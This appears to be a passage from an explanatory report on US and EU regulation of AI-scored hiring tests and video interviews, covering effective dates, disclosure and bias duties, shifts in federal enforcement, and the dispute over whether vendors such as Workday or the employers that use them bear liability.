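|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law | Video interviews that AI analyses | Since January 2020 |
| EU emotion recognition ban | Emotions inferred from biometric data at work | Since February 2025 |
| California civil rights regulations | Automated hiring decisions in all three formats | Since October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | AI used in hiring and other employment decisions | Since January 2026 |
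| Colorado AI law | Automated decisions in hiring and other fields | Apparently from January 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties | AI that evaluates job candidates | From December 2027 |

California's regulations treat the formats most evenly. Their examples of automated systems include computerised questions, puzzles and games, as well as software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. Under the regulations, measuring reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. Employers must keep the data for four years, and a court can take into account whether they tested for bias. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf counts as the employer's agent. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require many businesses in California to notify candidates before using software that largely replaces human judgment in a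 hiring decision.

The Illinois amendment prohibits employers from using AI in a way that discriminates, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for hiring, which extends the notice requirement to games and questionnaires. The older law also requires consent for video interviews, but the amendment does not require it for games or questionnaires.

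Colorado's original law would have required both developers and the companies using their software to document their assessments and to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then appear to have replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect. Many guides for employers therefore give outdated starting dates.

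The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, so guides that give the earlier date are out of date. Vendors will have to use representative data, manage risks and show that their systems comply with the act. Employers will have to provide human oversight, monitor the results and inform candidates. The act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A situational judgment test with a fixed answer key may therefore escape the duties that would apply to a game scored by a trained model, even though it might be just as unfair to the candidates it rejects.

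American federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, which calls the *Uniform Guidelines* unconstitutional, continues this policy. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself cannot repeal those laws.

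Candidates can still sue, but without a federal investigation they must find a lawyer and obtain the evidence themselves. Jones filed a charge with the EEOC in November 2023. The agency dismissed it and gave him 90 days to sue. The timing is consistent with the change of policy, but the complaint doesn't give the agency's reason, and Jones had alleged more than disparate impact. A dismissal like this doesn't mean the employer did nothing wrong. The Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII, not the ADA, so disability claims like those of Jones and D.K. have a firmer legal basis than race claims that depend on unequal results.

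### Who controls the test and who carries the risk

The employer makes the hiring decision and carries most of the legal duties, but it usually cannot inspect the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that employers often receive only a high-level summary, and that New York City's law lets vendors refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Vendors control the model but may never learn whom the employer hired, how those people performed, or whether a recruiter ignored the recommended pass mark.

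This can make it hard to assign blame, as the Intuit complaint shows. HireVue decided what its platform could caption, while Intuit decided how to answer D.K.'s request for a captioner and whether to turn on AI scoring. If the software did score her answers, the fault may have been in an outside company's transcription. The human captioner D.K. asked for would have helped her understand the questions but not corrected the transcript of her answers.

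Foley's *AI in Hiring*, a law firm's advice to employers, states that employers, not vendors, are responsible when a tool produces discriminatory outcomes. After the Workday rulings this is too absolute, at least in California. But it is right that a vendor's assurance that a test complies with the ADA does not release the employer from its own duties. The ACLU similarly argues that Aon may have misled its customers but that they are still legally obliged to check the tests they use, as JD Supra's *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack* notes.

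Vendors object to being held liable for other companies' decisions. In its November 2026 filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it "made none of the decisions" in dispute. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, each customer chooses which features to switch on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it acted as an agent. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age case.

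That last point is a strong objection to a group lawsuit, but candidates can rarely answer it without the vendor's records. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Rejection is therefore poor evidence that an applicant was scored. The features may still have had an effect, because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway. Testing for one would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

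The objection about customers' choices is weaker for some tests than for Workday's software. An employer that buys a pre-built game gets the vendor's measurements and scoring model, and may choose little more than the pass mark. If the model scores people with tremors inaccurately, it will do so for every customer. A successful claim against the vendor could get the model fixed for all of them, while one against an employer would change only that employer's hiring. But damages for thousands of applicants could bankrupt a vendor with ten employees, which might leave only large companies selling tests.

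Employers also object that sharing liability with a vendor still leaves them answering for faults they had no means of finding. Foley advises them to demand validation studies, bias results and a description of the training data, but a company with 200 staff has much less power to insist on this than CVS or Intuit. Vendors can also recover the cost of liability through higher prices, or through contracts that make the customer pay for claims arising from how it used the test. If both companies are defendants, each has a reason to blame the other's part of the system, and the candidate doesn't have access to either part.
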